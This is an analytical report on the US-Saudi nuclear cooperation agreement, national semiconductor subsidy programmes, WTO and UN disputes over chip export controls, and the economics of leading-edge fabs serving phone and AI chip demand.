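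The public text leaves out who would own and run such a plant. According to press reports, the United States would build and operate it as a "black box", so that Saudi staff would have no access to the centrifuges or their design. The Wall Street Journal reported that if the study comes out against enrichment, Saudi Arabia must wait ten years before developing the technology itself or seeking it from another country. Members of Congress have received two side letters that may contain these terms, but the letters remain classified, so the public has to judge the agreement without some of its most important provisions.

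Saudi Arabia does not have to adopt the Additional Protocol. It will instead accept a bilateral safeguards agreement that the IAEA's board must approve and its inspectors would carry out. This agreement has real force, but it covers only sites where the two countries work together.

| | Additional Protocol | US-Saudi safeguards agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | The whole country | Sites of joint nuclear work |
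| Notice before access | 24 hours, or 2 if inspectors are already on site | The same |
| Undeclared sites | Inspectors can request access | No assured access |
| Centrifuge research without uranium | Covered | Not covered at purely Saudi sites |
| Uranium mines and mills | Covered | Not covered if Saudi Arabia runs them alone |
| Environmental sampling | Can extend over wide areas | Specific locations only |

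A state that wanted a bomb would be more likely to build a second plant elsewhere, as Iran did at Fordow, than to use one full of American engineers. The bilateral agreement is least useful for detecting such a plant.

The NSG guidelines allow a safeguards arrangement approved by the IAEA's board only as a stopgap until the protocol is in force. The administration might argue that the bilateral agreement qualifies, since the board would have to approve it, but Saudi Arabia has declined the protocol for years. The administration's own proliferation assessment also says the kingdom "currently lacks comprehensive export control and dual-use regulations". That is a problem under another NSG criterion, though Saudi Arabia would have several years to fix it before anyone delivered a centrifuge.

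### Trump's statement and the documents

On 23 July, the day after the Saudi minister signed, President Donald Trump wrote on social media, "There will be no enrichment of material!" Mike Waltz, the American ambassador to the United Nations, went further a few days later and said that all the enrichment would take place in the United States.

The text sent to Congress contradicts Waltz and does not support Trump's promise. It refers to "a potential future pathway to cooperation on uranium enrichment" in both countries and limits the enrichment level. In July, before the text was public, Squassoni had argued that the two governments would hardly have negotiated special safeguards for sensitive plants if they had ruled such plants out.

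The documents do support a narrower reading of Trump's statement. Menton points out that the agreement does not oblige the United States to supply sensitive technology or authorise the transfer of restricted data. Saudi Arabia cannot enrich American-supplied uranium without a further written agreement, which a president could refuse to sign. But if the agreement takes effect in December 2026, the study would end in December 2028, about a month before Trump's term does, and his successor would probably have to decide whether to keep the promise.

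Trump also wrote that approval was "totally subject" to Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, the 2020 framework under which several Arab states recognised Israel. That condition does not appear in the text either. The Arab Gulf States Institute's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) reports that White House officials still insist on it, while Saudi officials have avoided contradicting them.

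### The case for the agreement

The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) promises exports, well-paid jobs and a partnership lasting decades. A report to Congress, quoted by PBS, said "inaction and indecision" by earlier administrations had let competitors get ahead of American industry.

Commercial benefits are plausible but not assured. The Express Tribune's *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (2026) describes a 30-year deal for Westinghouse's AP1000 reactors, worth tens of billions of dollars. Two Canada-based firms, Cameco and Brookfield, own Westinghouse, so some of the profit would leave the United States. The agreement commits Saudi Arabia to "qualified suppliers", but the two governments can add foreign companies to the list. The Arms Control Association's *Why the U.S. Senate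 Should Reject the Proposed U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) describes a side letter that reportedly lets the kingdom choose foreign firms that offer better terms. American reactors will probably cost more and take longer to build than Russian or South Korean ones. Washington made similar promises about its 2008 agreement with India, and no American company has sold a reactor there since.

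A better argument is that suppliers gain influence. A supplier whose engineers work in a country's plants for decades learns much about its nuclear programme and can threaten to withdraw. According to The New Republic, this was part of the reason the Biden administration wanted Saudi Arabia to cooperate only with the United States. Administration officials worried that Beijing or Moscow might be less careful with sensitive technology. On this view, a plant that Americans own and operate is safer than one that Saudi Arabia builds with a rival's help.

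That comparison assumes a rival would help. Russia and China both cooperate with Saudi Arabia on nuclear energy, but neither has given it enrichment technology, and Rosatom would rather sell Saudi Arabia fuel. Their dealings with India and Pakistan show that the two suppliers might ignore the NSG's rules for a good enough customer. Saudi Arabia could also turn to Pakistan, which is outside the group and has its own centrifuges. A rival might still supply a plant, but nobody has published evidence of an offer.

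Nephew gives the agreement a qualified defence. He thinks it is sensible to study the economics first, because a Saudi decision to build a plant after an unfavourable study would be an obvious warning. He also sees value in the black box, but only as a supplement to inspections. He would require Saudi Arabia to accept the Additional Protocol, or an equally strong regional inspectorate, only if it enriched uranium. His proposal would keep most of the reactor business while addressing the agreement's largest weakness.

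### The case against it

Critics point first to statements by Saudi leaders. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman told CBS in 2018 that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, "we will follow suit as soon as possible." Foreign ministers have made similar remarks. In its assessment, the administration calls the crown prince's statements "concerning" but gives weight to Saudi Arabia's repeated support for the NPT. There is no evidence that Saudi Arabia has broken the treaty. The threat applies only if Iran develops a bomb, but that possibility is no longer remote now that Iran's parliament is debating withdrawal from the NPT.

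A black-box arrangement may also fail to keep centrifuge designs secret. Urenco already withholds its designs from the people who run its plants in Europe and the United States, but Squassoni notes that some American staff and regulators have received classified details for safety reasons. Saudi regulators might ask for the same details. Saudi Arabia could also seize the plant after a dispute, or an enemy could attack it. How far such arrangements can limit these risks depends on who controls the plant and what the host's engineers learn.

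Even if no technology leaked from the plant, other governments could cite it as a precedent. The Emirates could invoke their right to renegotiate the gold standard, and Turkey and Egypt might ask for the same terms. Iran, which has long objected to restrictions that other NPT members escape, would find it easier to refuse both the Additional Protocol and the 15-to-20-year suspension of enrichment that Trump has sought. Nephew asks whether Washington would accept a Chinese enrichment plant in Cuba with only Chinese safeguards, or a Russian one in Iran. The United States has never transferred enrichment technology to a state without nuclear weapons, and the Arms Control Association's *From Rulemaker to Rulebreaker?* (2026) argues that doing so now would damage the standards Washington promoted in 2011.

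The precedent argument is strong because it doesn't depend on Saudi Arabia wanting a bomb or on the study's outcome, since other customers can already ask for a study of their own. Its prediction that many countries will follow is weaker, because most of them have little need for a plant and some would struggle to pay for one.

### The review in Congress

A 123 agreement of this kind takes effect unless both chambers of Congress pass a resolution of disapproval within 90 days of continuous session. If the president vetoes the resolution, both chambers need two-thirds majorities to override him. Long recesses don't count toward the 90 days, so the review was still running in December.

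Zengerle (2026) reported in *US Democrats look to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal* that Democrats introduced a resolution in the House in September. Senators Jeff Merkley and Edward Markey introduced theirs on 15 October. Markey and Marco Rubio, then a senator, had earlier written a bill that would have required Saudi Arabia to accept the Additional Protocol and give up enrichment and reprocessing. Rubio, now secretary of state, has recommended an agreement that requires neither.

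On 1 December the two sponsors said they expected a Senate vote late that week or early the next. The Express Tribune wrote that the resolution was unlikely to pass both chambers, which Republicans control until January. Some Republicans have objected too. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) quotes Senator John Kennedy as uncomfortable with the terms and reports Senator John Barrasso's warning that the deal could make it harder to get Iran to stop enriching. On 3 December AGSI expected the agreement to take effect later in the month.

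Democrats won both chambers in November's elections, so they could try to attach conditions. Congress did this with China by making export licences depend on certification that China was meeting non-proliferation conditions. Trump could veto such a law, but the new majorities would also control hearings and could demand the side letters.

### South Korea's request

South Korea has wanted enrichment and reprocessing for much longer than Saudi Arabia, and has a better civilian case. Its roughly 26 reactors need more than 3.5 million SWU a year, enough to support an efficient enrichment plant. It resents the contrast with Japan, whose agreement with the United States gives advance consent for reprocessing. It has also accepted the Additional Protocol. But it ran a secret weapons programme in the 1970s, and in 2004 it disclosed that its scientists had enriched a tiny amount of uranium in undeclared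 experiments.

South Korea still has no enrichment or reprocessing plant. Its current 123 agreement with the United States allows enrichment below 20 percent if a high-level commission of the two governments agrees. Washington long opposed using that option, but Trump reversed the policy in November 2025, when the two countries issued a joint statement supporting a process towards both enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful purposes. By September 2026 they were negotiating the scope of an enrichment programme. The plan does not include American centrifuges, so South Korea would have to use its own technology or find another supplier.

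South Korea builds its own reactors and competes with Westinghouse abroad, so it did not win this concession as a reactor customer. The November statement also covered tariffs, military cooperation and a South Korean pledge to invest $350 billion in the United States. A government can evidently gain flexibility on enrichment by offering other kinds of business. In 1976 Washington used South Korea's need for a reactor loan to stop a reprocessing plant, but it no longer has that kind of leverage.

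## What do states claim when they claim chip sovereignty?

Saudi Arabia and South Korea have to negotiate US consent before they can enrich American-supplied uranium. A government that wants a chip factory needs no such consent and can pay a company to build one, as China, the European Union, Japan, India and the United States are all doing. All five cite security of supply, but their goals are not all the same.

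A government that claims chip sovereignty wants the chips it considers essential to be made on its territory or under its control. Sovereignty through location means that the factory is inside the country, though a foreign company may own it. Sovereignty through ownership means that a domestic company owns the plant and preferably has the manufacturing know-how. Programmes also differ in which chips they fund. Cars, appliances and industrial machines mostly use older chips, made on processes of about 28 nm and above, while phone processors and AI accelerators need the most advanced processes.

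### Five national programmes

| | Headline money | Main processes | Control sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 687 billion yuan (about $95 billion) in three national funds | Older chips, plus the most advanced China can make | Domestic ownership |
| European Union | €43 billion, public and private | Mostly 12 nm and older | Location |
| Japan | 10 trillion yen for chips and AI to fiscal 2030 | 12 to 28 nm, and 2 nm | Both |
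| India | 760 billion rupees (about $10 billion in 2021) | 28 nm and older | Mixed |
| United States | $52.7 billion, plus tax credits | Mostly 4 nm and newer | Mainly location |

These sums are not strictly comparable. China's figures are the capital of investment funds, which expect shares in return for their money. The European figure includes private money, and the European Court of Auditors found in 2025 that the European Commission was directly responsible for only about 5 percent of the expected funding.

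China started first, with 2014 State Council guidelines that described chips as a strategic industry on which both economic development and national security depend. The council wanted Chinese firms to mass-produce 14 and 16 nm chips by 2020 and to match the best in the world in the main stages of production by 2030. Under the Made in China 2025 plan, published a year later, Chinese suppliers were to provide 70 percent of core components and materials by 2025. SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker, reached 14 nm in 2019 and made a 7 nm-class phone processor for Huawei without EUV lithography in 2023. In October 2025 the Communist Party's leadership called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips during the 2026–2030 plan.

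Beijing now cites American export controls as a reason for this effort, but the effort began before them. According to Steinfeld's *Chips, China and Choke Points*, an article in a New York University law journal, the United States first used export controls explicitly meant to keep chip technology from Chinese companies during the first Trump administration. Washington put Huawei on its restricted list in May 2019 and SMIC in December 2020. In October 2022 it imposed what amounted to an embargo on technology for making advanced chips in China. Steinfeld argues, plausibly, that the controls have given Chinese firms and officials a stronger motive to invest at home, which explains the programme's urgency since 2019.

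The European Chips Act came into force in September 2023, after a shortage of cheap chips stopped car production lines. Its stated purposes are to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers and make the supply chain more resilient. The European Union wants to produce 20 percent of the world's chips by value by 2030. The EU's auditors thought it very unlikely to reach that target and cited a forecast of 11.7 percent. Intel had planned to build a leading-edge fab in Magdeburg with about €10 billion from the German government, but cancelled it in July 2025. The main surviving project is a plant in Dresden that will make 12 to 28 nm chips. TSMC owns 70 percent of it, Germany is contributing €5 billion, and production is due to start in late 2027. The European Commission has since planned a second Chips Act.

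Japan made half the world's chips in the late 1980s and wants to regain some of that share. The economy ministry's strategy, first published in 2021, treats chips as a matter of economic security. The ministry aims to triple the sales of companies making chips in Japan, from 5 trillion yen in 2020 to 15 trillion in 2030. The government pays TSMC and its Japanese partners to make chips in Kumamoto, where their first plant started production in late 2024. In February 2026 TSMC's chief executive told Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi that the company intended to make 3 nm chips at its second plant there. The government also supports Rapidus, which Toyota, Sony and six other Japanese firms founded in 2022 to make 2 nm chips with technology from IBM. Rapidus showed its first working 2 nm transistors in July 2025 and aims for mass production in fiscal 2027. The government has planned about 2.9 trillion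 yen of support for the company by then.

India had no commercial chip fab when its cabinet approved the Semicon India programme in December 2021. The cabinet argued that trusted sources of chips were important for the security of critical information infrastructure. The central government pays up to half the cost of an approved project, and state governments add more. The largest project is a fab at Dholera in Gujarat, which Tata is building with technology from Taiwan's Powerchip to make chips from 28 to 110 nm. Tata aimed to make its first chips by the end of 2026. Most of the other approved projects test and package chips instead of making them, including a memory plant that the American company Micron has built nearby.

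The US Congress passed the CHIPS Act in July 2022 to bring important parts of the chip supply chain back from Asia. The Commerce Department set a goal of at least two large clusters of leading-edge logic fabs by 2030. TSMC has been making 4 nm chips in Arizona since late 2024 and has raised its planned investment there to $165 billion. Intel began production on its newest process in Arizona in 2025. Companies that accept grants must agree not to expand advanced production in China for ten years, so the programme restricts China's supply as well as protecting American supply.

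### Older chips and leading-edge chips

Only some of this money buys sensitive capacity. A fab limited to 28 nm can't make a competitive AI accelerator, because the chip would need far more silicon and power to do the same work. India's fab at Dholera and Europe's at Dresden therefore give other governments little to restrict, and nobody has tried to stop them as Washington tried to stop reprocessing plants in the 1970s.

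These plants also have the more straightforward civilian justification. Carmakers use hundreds of older chips in each vehicle, and a missing chip worth less than a euro can hold up a finished car. A government that wants to protect its car industry from shortages does not need 2 nm production. The United States acknowledged the difference by setting aside $2 billion of its $39 billion in manufacturing subsidies for older chips.

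Older chips can still give a supplier leverage. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative concluded that China was using unfair methods to dominate production of these chips and scheduled tariffs to begin in June 2027. In this case the United States was objecting to dependence on China, not to what China might do with the chips.

Japan, the United States and China are paying for leading-edge fabs, and all three present AI as one of the main civilian reasons to have them. Japan's budget covers chips and AI together. The United States wants a secure source of accelerators for its own companies, and Huawei's accelerators come from the same SMIC processes as its phone processors. These governments are open about AI, the restricted use, whereas Iran's critics say it hid the restricted use of enrichment behind a civilian one.

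### Location, ownership and foreign tools

The EU, Japan and the United States all set targets for chip production inside their borders, regardless of who owns the plants, so TSMC's fabs in Dresden, Kumamoto and Arizona all count towards them. A local plant keeps working if a blockade cuts off Taiwan, at least until it runs out of imported materials. The host government can also give it orders in an emergency. Under the European Chips Act, for example, the Commission can require subsidised fabs to put certain customers first during a supply crisis.

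The host gets less control over the technology. Taiwan requires TSMC to keep its newest process at home, so its Arizona fab will remain behind. Washington has also begun to seek ownership, and in August 2025 it converted unpaid grants and other awards into a stake of about 10 percent in Intel. The Japanese government has gone further with Rapidus by investing directly and taking a golden share, which lets it veto major decisions.

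Nexperia shows that having fabs in Europe may not secure the supply of chips when the owner and the last stage of production are elsewhere. The company is based in the Netherlands and makes simple car chips in Hamburg and Manchester, but its owner, Wingtech, is Chinese, and it packages most of its chips in China. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government took powers over the company under a 1952 emergency law, fearing that Wingtech would move production capacity out of Europe. Days later Beijing blocked exports from Nexperia's packaging plants in China, and carmakers on three continents began to run short. The Dutch suspended the order in November.

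A domestic company with a domestic fab still needs other countries' permission for some sales. Steinfeld explains the foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology, equipment or software. In 2020 the United States used the rule to stop foreign factories from supplying Huawei. The rule now has eight versions, and since December 2024 one of them can cover chipmaking equipment with any American content at all. Nearly every advanced fab uses American tools, so Rapidus could own its plant outright and still need an American licence to supply certain customers.

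By this standard, China is the only one of the five seeking full sovereignty, because it wants the fabs, the companies that own them, and the companies that make the tools. Its aim is also the most expensive and the furthest from completion. The other four accept dependence on allies and try to limit it. Their programmes are closer to Japan's enrichment plant at Rokkasho, which would still have left Japan importing its uranium, than to a bid for self-sufficiency.

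### What trade law protects

A state is free to build a fab, and World Trade Organization (WTO) rules limit only how it pays for one. Governments may not tie subsidies to exports or to the use of domestic goods instead of imports, and other members can challenge a subsidy that harms their industries. In 2004, the United States brought the first WTO complaint against China, over its tax on chips. China charged a 17 percent value-added tax on chips but refunded most of it to domestic producers. Within four months of the complaint, China agreed to end the refunds.

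A right to require other countries to sell the tools and chips would be more valuable, and WTO law contains something like it. Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main treaty on goods, bans most export restrictions other than taxes, including those that governments apply through licences. Article I forbids members to treat one member's trade less favourably than another's. Both articles cover chips and chipmaking machines, and both are firmer than Article IV of the NPT, which requires suppliers to cooperate but lets them refuse particular sales.

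A GATT panel applied Article XI to chips in 1988. Japan had promised the United States that its companies would stop selling chips too cheaply abroad, and it enforced that promise by monitoring export prices and taking up to three months to issue export licences. European governments complained that they were paying more as a result. The panel found that the monitoring and delays together amounted to an illegal export restriction, although Japan had never formally banned a sale.

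But GATT also has a security exception, Article XXI. A member may take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, if the action falls into one of three categories. The first covers fissionable materials, such as enriched uranium, and the materials they come from. The second covers arms, and other goods traded directly or indirectly to supply a military establishment. The third covers action taken in time of war "or other emergency in international relations". A country that refuses to export uranium can use the first category without proving anything about its buyer. Chips have no category of their own, so a country that refuses to export them has to justify its refusal under the second or third.

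For decades governments treated the exception as something each could judge for itself. In 1949 Czechoslovakia complained that American export licensing discriminated against it. The other members rejected the complaint by 17 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions, and one delegate argued that every country had to be the final judge of its own security.

WTO panels have since taken a narrower view. In a 2019 case about Russia's limits on Ukrainian goods in transit, the panel held that it could decide for itself whether an emergency existed. A member could choose its own response, but it had to identify its security interest in good faith and show a plausible connection between that interest and the response. Russia won because its conflict with Ukraine qualified as an emergency. In December 2022 another panel rejected the American defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium, finding that a worldwide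 glut of metal was not an emergency in international relations. A few days later, in a case about labels on goods from Hong Kong, a third panel held that such an emergency required a breakdown, or near breakdown, in relations between states.

### China's complaint against the chip controls

China filed its own complaint on 12 December 2022, three days after the steel ruling. It argued that the October controls broke the rules on export restrictions and equal treatment, and added claims under the WTO agreements on services, investment and intellectual property. The United States agreed to talk but replied that the WTO could not review questions of national security.

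Washington would find the case hard to defend under the law as the panels have stated it. The controls operate through export licences and treat China differently from other members, so they look like breaches of Articles XI and I unless the exception applies. Relations with China are tense, but the two countries still trade on a huge scale and hold summits, which does not suggest a near breakdown. The military-supply category offers a more promising defence. Steinfeld quotes the State Department's description of China's military-civil fusion policy as removing barriers between civilian research and the defence industry. If that is accurate, any advanced chip sold to a Chinese company might indirectly supply the army. But the exception refers to trade for the purpose of supplying a military, and most buyers of phones and cloud computing have no such purpose. A ban on sales to military laboratories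 would fit that wording much better than an embargo on a whole class of fabs.

China may never test this argument. Three years after filing the complaint, it had still not asked for a panel. A victory would bring little, because the United States could stop the ruling from taking effect by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, as it did with the steel decisions. The Appellate Body cannot hear cases because the United States has blocked new judges since before 2019.

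China also has its own reasons to want a broad exception. In 2014 it lost a WTO case over its export limits on rare earths, metals that many high-technology products need, and it dropped the quotas. It has since introduced export licences for several such materials and defends them on security grounds. A precedent against American chip controls would help anyone challenging those licences.

### The "inalienable right of all States"

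At the United Nations, China has sought political endorsement of its case rather than a ruling. It has sponsored four General Assembly resolutions with the same title, beginning with *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021). The Assembly passed a second version in 2022 and a third in 2024, both of which recognise an "inalienable right of all States" to join in the "fullest possible exchange" of goods and know-how for peaceful purposes.

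The clause takes nearly all its wording from Article IV of the NPT, but the drafters rearranged it.

| | Article IV | 2022 and 2024 resolutions |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the right | Parties to the treaty | All states |
| What "inalienable" describes | Developing and using nuclear energy | Taking part in exchange |
| Field | Nuclear energy | Any peaceful purpose |
| What others must do | "Undertake to facilitate" exchange | The Assembly "urges" them to promote cooperation |
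| Limits | Conformity with Articles I and II | Must not be "abused for proliferation purposes" |

Article IV uses "inalienable" only for what a country does with its own nuclear industry, while China's text applies it to the right that depends on other countries' cooperation. China's text also isn't limited to nuclear energy and doesn't require a state to belong to a treaty, so a state can claim this right without accepting obligations in return.

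The resolutions can also be read more modestly, as a summary of three existing rights, none of which covers semiconductors. They begin by recalling the NPT and the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, and each of those treaties has its own clause on exchange for peaceful purposes. Neither resolution mentions chips. Even on the broadest reading, the right in the resolutions is a right to trade and share information, which a country could enjoy fully without owning a leading-edge fab.

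China favors the broad reading. In its submission to a 2022 report by the UN Secretary-General, which collected governments' views under the same title, China claims a right to use science and technology of every kind. It lists semiconductors and artificial intelligence among the fields in which "certain States" restrict or block normal transfers.

In its 2024 text, the Assembly complained more strongly about export restrictions than it had in 2022, but asked less of export control groups. In 2022 it noted that undue restrictions on exports to developing countries "persist". Two years later it called them "undue and increasing" and complained of unilateral coercive measures that violate international law. In 2022 it had also asked export control groups to open their membership to all states and to ensure "no restrictions" on goods that developing countries need for peaceful purposes. In 2024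 it asked only that the groups be inclusive, "in line with their respective mandates", and impose no undue restrictions.

### Four votes and their legal weight

The Assembly adopted the first resolution on 24 December 2021 by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. In December 2022 the vote was 94 to 53, with 28 abstentions. China had gained 16 supporters while the number of votes against had not changed, but its supporters were still just short of half the UN's 193 members. The Assembly adopted the 2024 version on 2 December. United Nations records list 28 sponsors for the revised draft, including Russia, Pakistan, Cuba and Nigeria, and China is the only sponsor that makes advanced chips.

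A fourth version passed the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, at the end of October 2026, according to *Foreign Ministry: China's Resolution on Peaceful Use of Technology Wins Broad International Support*, from the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026). The full Assembly adopted it on 4 December, Beijing time. Wan and Cao (2026), of the state news agency Xinhua, reported that foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said it had again passed with a high number of votes, though he gave no figures. Guo connected the resolution to the rapid development of AI and condemned the building of a technological "iron curtain".

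None of these votes obliges anyone to sell anything. Article 11 of the UN Charter allows the Assembly to make recommendations on disarmament to member states and the Security Council, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the First Committee. Only the Council can issue orders like those it gave Iran in 2006.

A court may still eventually treat a principle in Assembly resolutions as customary law if nearly all states vote for it and act as if it bound them. But in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice found that a series of resolutions had not met this standard, partly because many states had voted against them or abstained. An arbitrator reached a similar conclusion in 1977 about the Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States, a 1974 Assembly resolution that included a right to benefit from advances in science and technology.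 The Charter had passed by 120 votes to 6, but the opponents included leading industrial countries. Many more states have opposed China's resolutions, including many of those whose exports the resolutions are meant to free.

The wording also limits the effect of the 2024 resolution, which urges states not to maintain restrictions "incompatible with the obligations undertaken". A government that considers its chip controls lawful has no such restrictions to remove. In practice, the resolution keeps the subject on the UN's agenda, where China hopes to take it further. In 2022 China suggested annual meetings, a high-level conference every two years and a group of government experts, and the 2024 text mentions "guiding principles" as a possible next step.

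### China's case and the states that voted no

China argues that suppliers have turned non-proliferation rules into a means of economic competition. In its submission to the Secretary-General, it accuses certain states of blacklisting companies, controlling goods that are not on any agreed list and pressing allies to do the same. It compares this to CoCom, the committee through which Western governments restricted exports to the Soviet bloc. It also wants exporters, importers and users to negotiate the control lists together.

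Australia replies in the same report that no evidence shows the export control groups ever caused a country to refuse a peaceful export. It says members refuse a sale only when their own officials see an unacceptable risk that it will help a weapons programme. Australia also warns that if the groups had to open their discussions to everyone, members would share less intelligence and then refuse more sales out of caution. Canada sees little to gain from a parallel system at the UN, and the United States called the 2021 resolution an attempt "to address a problem that does not exist".

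This defence works fairly well for nuclear, chemical and missile technology, where the groups publish guidelines and aim at particular weapons. It works much less well for chips. The United States issued its October 2022 rules after these submissions and outside the groups. Steinfeld describes their purpose as slowing China's AI, supercomputing and advanced weapons. Under the rules, a Chinese-owned advanced fab faces refusal whatever it plans to make, so a company that wanted to produce only phone processors could truthfully say that it had lost a peaceful import.

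Washington also told the Secretary-General that its controls apply to 1 percent or less of world trade and that it denies only a single-digit percentage of licence applications. In *Working Paper on UNGA Resolution “Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses”* (2024), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs replied that this 1 percent is the cutting-edge equipment that poorer countries need to catch up. It added, without giving figures, that most denied applicants are in developing countries. China's argument about the 1 percent is stronger, because a leading-edge fab depends on a few machines from very few suppliers, and a refusal that barely shows up in trade statistics can stop the plant. Denial rates also leave out companies that never apply because they expect to be refused.

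The European Union and China have both overstated what the Secretary-General found. The Secretary-General's report is a collection of letters from governments, and the Secretary-General did not investigate the claims in them. United Nations' *First Committee Considers Constraints on Dual-Use Technology Exports* records that in the 2022 debate the Czech delegate, speaking for the European Union, said the report contained no evidence of excessive controls. China's working paper cites the same report for "many specific examples" of undue restrictions.

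New Zealand denied that exporters impose undue restrictions and that unilateral measures break international law when it explained its vote on the 2024 draft (New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade, *United Nations General Assembly*). In separate votes, it opposed the paragraph complaining of those restrictions and the paragraph on further dialogue and guiding principles. It did not mention the paragraph on the inalienable right. The critics seem to worry less about that phrase than about a process that might give importers a say in what exporters may refuse.

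Both sides in the votes accept that states may control exports of goods with both civil and military uses. China's working paper says every state has the sovereign right to do so "as necessary", and Australia bases its opposition on the same right. They disagree about who decides what is necessary, though China has not always wanted importers to have a say either. In October 2025 it announced licensing rules for foreign-made products containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, with case-by-case review for some materials going to advanced chip production. Those rules resembled the American ones that China had condemned at the UN for four years. China suspended its rules a month later as part of a trade truce with the United States.

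## Can consumer demand sustain a leading-edge fab that also makes AI chips?

A government can pay to build a fab, but the fab then needs years of orders from customers. Phone makers used to be the most important of these, and in 2019 phones brought in about half of TSMC's revenue. By the third quarter of 2026 their share had fallen to 21 percent, and the company was planning its new fabs mainly around AI. Phone chips still matter to a new chipmaker because they are small. A process with enough defects to ruin most large AI chips can still produce enough working phone chips to make a profit.

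### What a fab costs and how full it has to be

TechNode's *TSMC to expand 2nm capacity to 10 fabs* (2025) put the cost of a new 2 nm fab in Taiwan at about $9.3 billion. Three such fabs would make more than 100,000 wafers a month. American plants appear to cost much more. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei announced another $100 billion for Arizona, bringing the total to $265 billion, and said the new money would probably build four or more plants. That is up to $25 billion per plant, although some of the plants will package chips instead of making wafers. The Taiwanese figure may also leave out some of the machinery. One EUV machine costs about $200 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike*.

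Suppose a fab can make 400,000 wafers a year and spreads its building cost over five years, as TSMC does with most of its equipment. If the fab runs full, that cost comes to about $4,650 per wafer for the $9.3 billion plant and $12,500 for the $25 billion plant, and both figures double if it runs half full.

TechNode's *TSMC nears 2nm rollout with per wafer prices climbing to $30,000* (2025) cites Taiwanese press reports that put the price of a 2 nm wafer at $30,000. If materials, staff, power and upkeep took $10,000 of that (a round number for illustration), the cheaper fab would break even at 93,000 wafers a year, or 23 percent of its capacity. The more expensive one would need 250,000, or about 63 percent. Neither figure includes the cost of researching the process. Wei said that developing a new generation, building the capacity and reaching full production now take five to seven years.

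China's SMIC has recently benefited from running its fabs nearly full. Depreciation makes up about 42 percent of its cost of sales, according to Ifeng's *SMIC's third-quarter revenue and gross margin beat guidance* (2026). Between the second and third quarters of 2026, SMIC's capacity utilization rose from 93.7 to 97.3 percent. Revenue rose by $184 million while the cost of sales fell slightly, though a more profitable mix of products also helped.

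### Phones and AI in TSMC's revenue

TSMC breaks down its revenue by the kind of device its chips go into. The high-performance computing (HPC) category includes AI accelerators, but TweakTown's *TSMC posts $33.1 billion for the quarter, its best quarter in history* notes that it also includes processors for ordinary desktops and laptops. HPC's share of revenue therefore overstates AI's share.

| Quarter | HPC | Smartphones |
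|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 57% | 30% |
| Q4 2025 | 55% | 32% |
| Q1 2026 | 61% | 26% |
| Q2 2026 | 66% | 22% |
| Q3 2026 | 68% | 21% |

TSMC's phone revenue was nearly flat, at roughly $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $9.8 billion a year later, while its total revenue rose from $33.1 billion to $46.7 billion. Nearly all of the growth came from HPC, where revenue rose from about $19 billion to $32 billion.

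At that rate phones bring in about $39 billion a year, while TSMC plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on new plant and equipment in 2026. Phone customers could support a smaller leading-edge company, but not the present expansion. In Wallstreetcn's transcript of TSMC's October 2026 call, Wei said rising component prices were putting pressure on consumer markets, while demand for the most advanced processes was extremely strong. But Wei gave both phones and AI as reasons for more than doubling 2 nm capacity in 2027.

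These figures are awkward for a government that justifies a leading-edge fab by pointing to demand for phones. The phone orders are real, but the company that knows the market best is building mostly for data centres.

### How many chips a wafer yields

Take a standard wafer, 300 mm across, and two chips. One measures 105 square mm, about the size of the main processor in an expensive phone. The other measures 814 square mm, the size of the chip in Nvidia's H100 accelerator. For a wafer of diameter d and a chip of area A, a common estimate of the number of whole chips is:

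N = πd² / (4A) − πd / √(2A)

The first term divides the wafer's area by the chip's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete chips around the edge. The formula gives 608 whole phone chips per wafer (673.2 − 65.0) and 63 whole AI chips (86.8 − 23.4).

Some of those chips will not work. If flaws fall at random on the wafer, with an average of D per square centimetre, and a single flaw ruins a chip, the yield is:

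Y = exp(−A × D)

A is the chip's area in square centimetres, which is 1.05 for the phone chip and 8.14 for the AI chip. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 90 percent of the phone chips and 44 percent of the AI chips work. A wafer therefore gives about 547 working phone chips or 28 working AI chips.

At that rate, 100 million phone chips need about 183,000 wafers, which could instead carry about 5.1 million working AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* suggests that TSMC will be able to start about 90,000 2 nm wafers a month by the end of 2026, so 183,000 wafers is roughly two months of production. Diverting 2% of the 183,000 wafers would yield about 102,000 AI chips, slightly more than the 100,000 H100s with which Elon Musk's xAI opened its Memphis data centre in 2024.

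The two fabs in the earlier example would break even at about 51 million and 137 million phone chips a year. Apple sells more than 200 million iPhones a year, so its orders could fill one such fab. Very few other companies sell that many expensive phones, and a country without such a customer would have to find other buyers or pay for idle machines.

### Why phone chips can pay for a poor process

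New processes start with more flaws than mature ones. The table applies the same two formulas at higher defect rates.

| Defects per square cm | Phone chip yield | Good phone chips per wafer | AI chip yield | Good AI chips per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 547 | 44% | 28 |
| 0.2 | 81% | 493 | 20% | 12 |
| 0.3 | 73% | 444 | 8.7% | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 59% | 360 | 1.7% | 1.1 |

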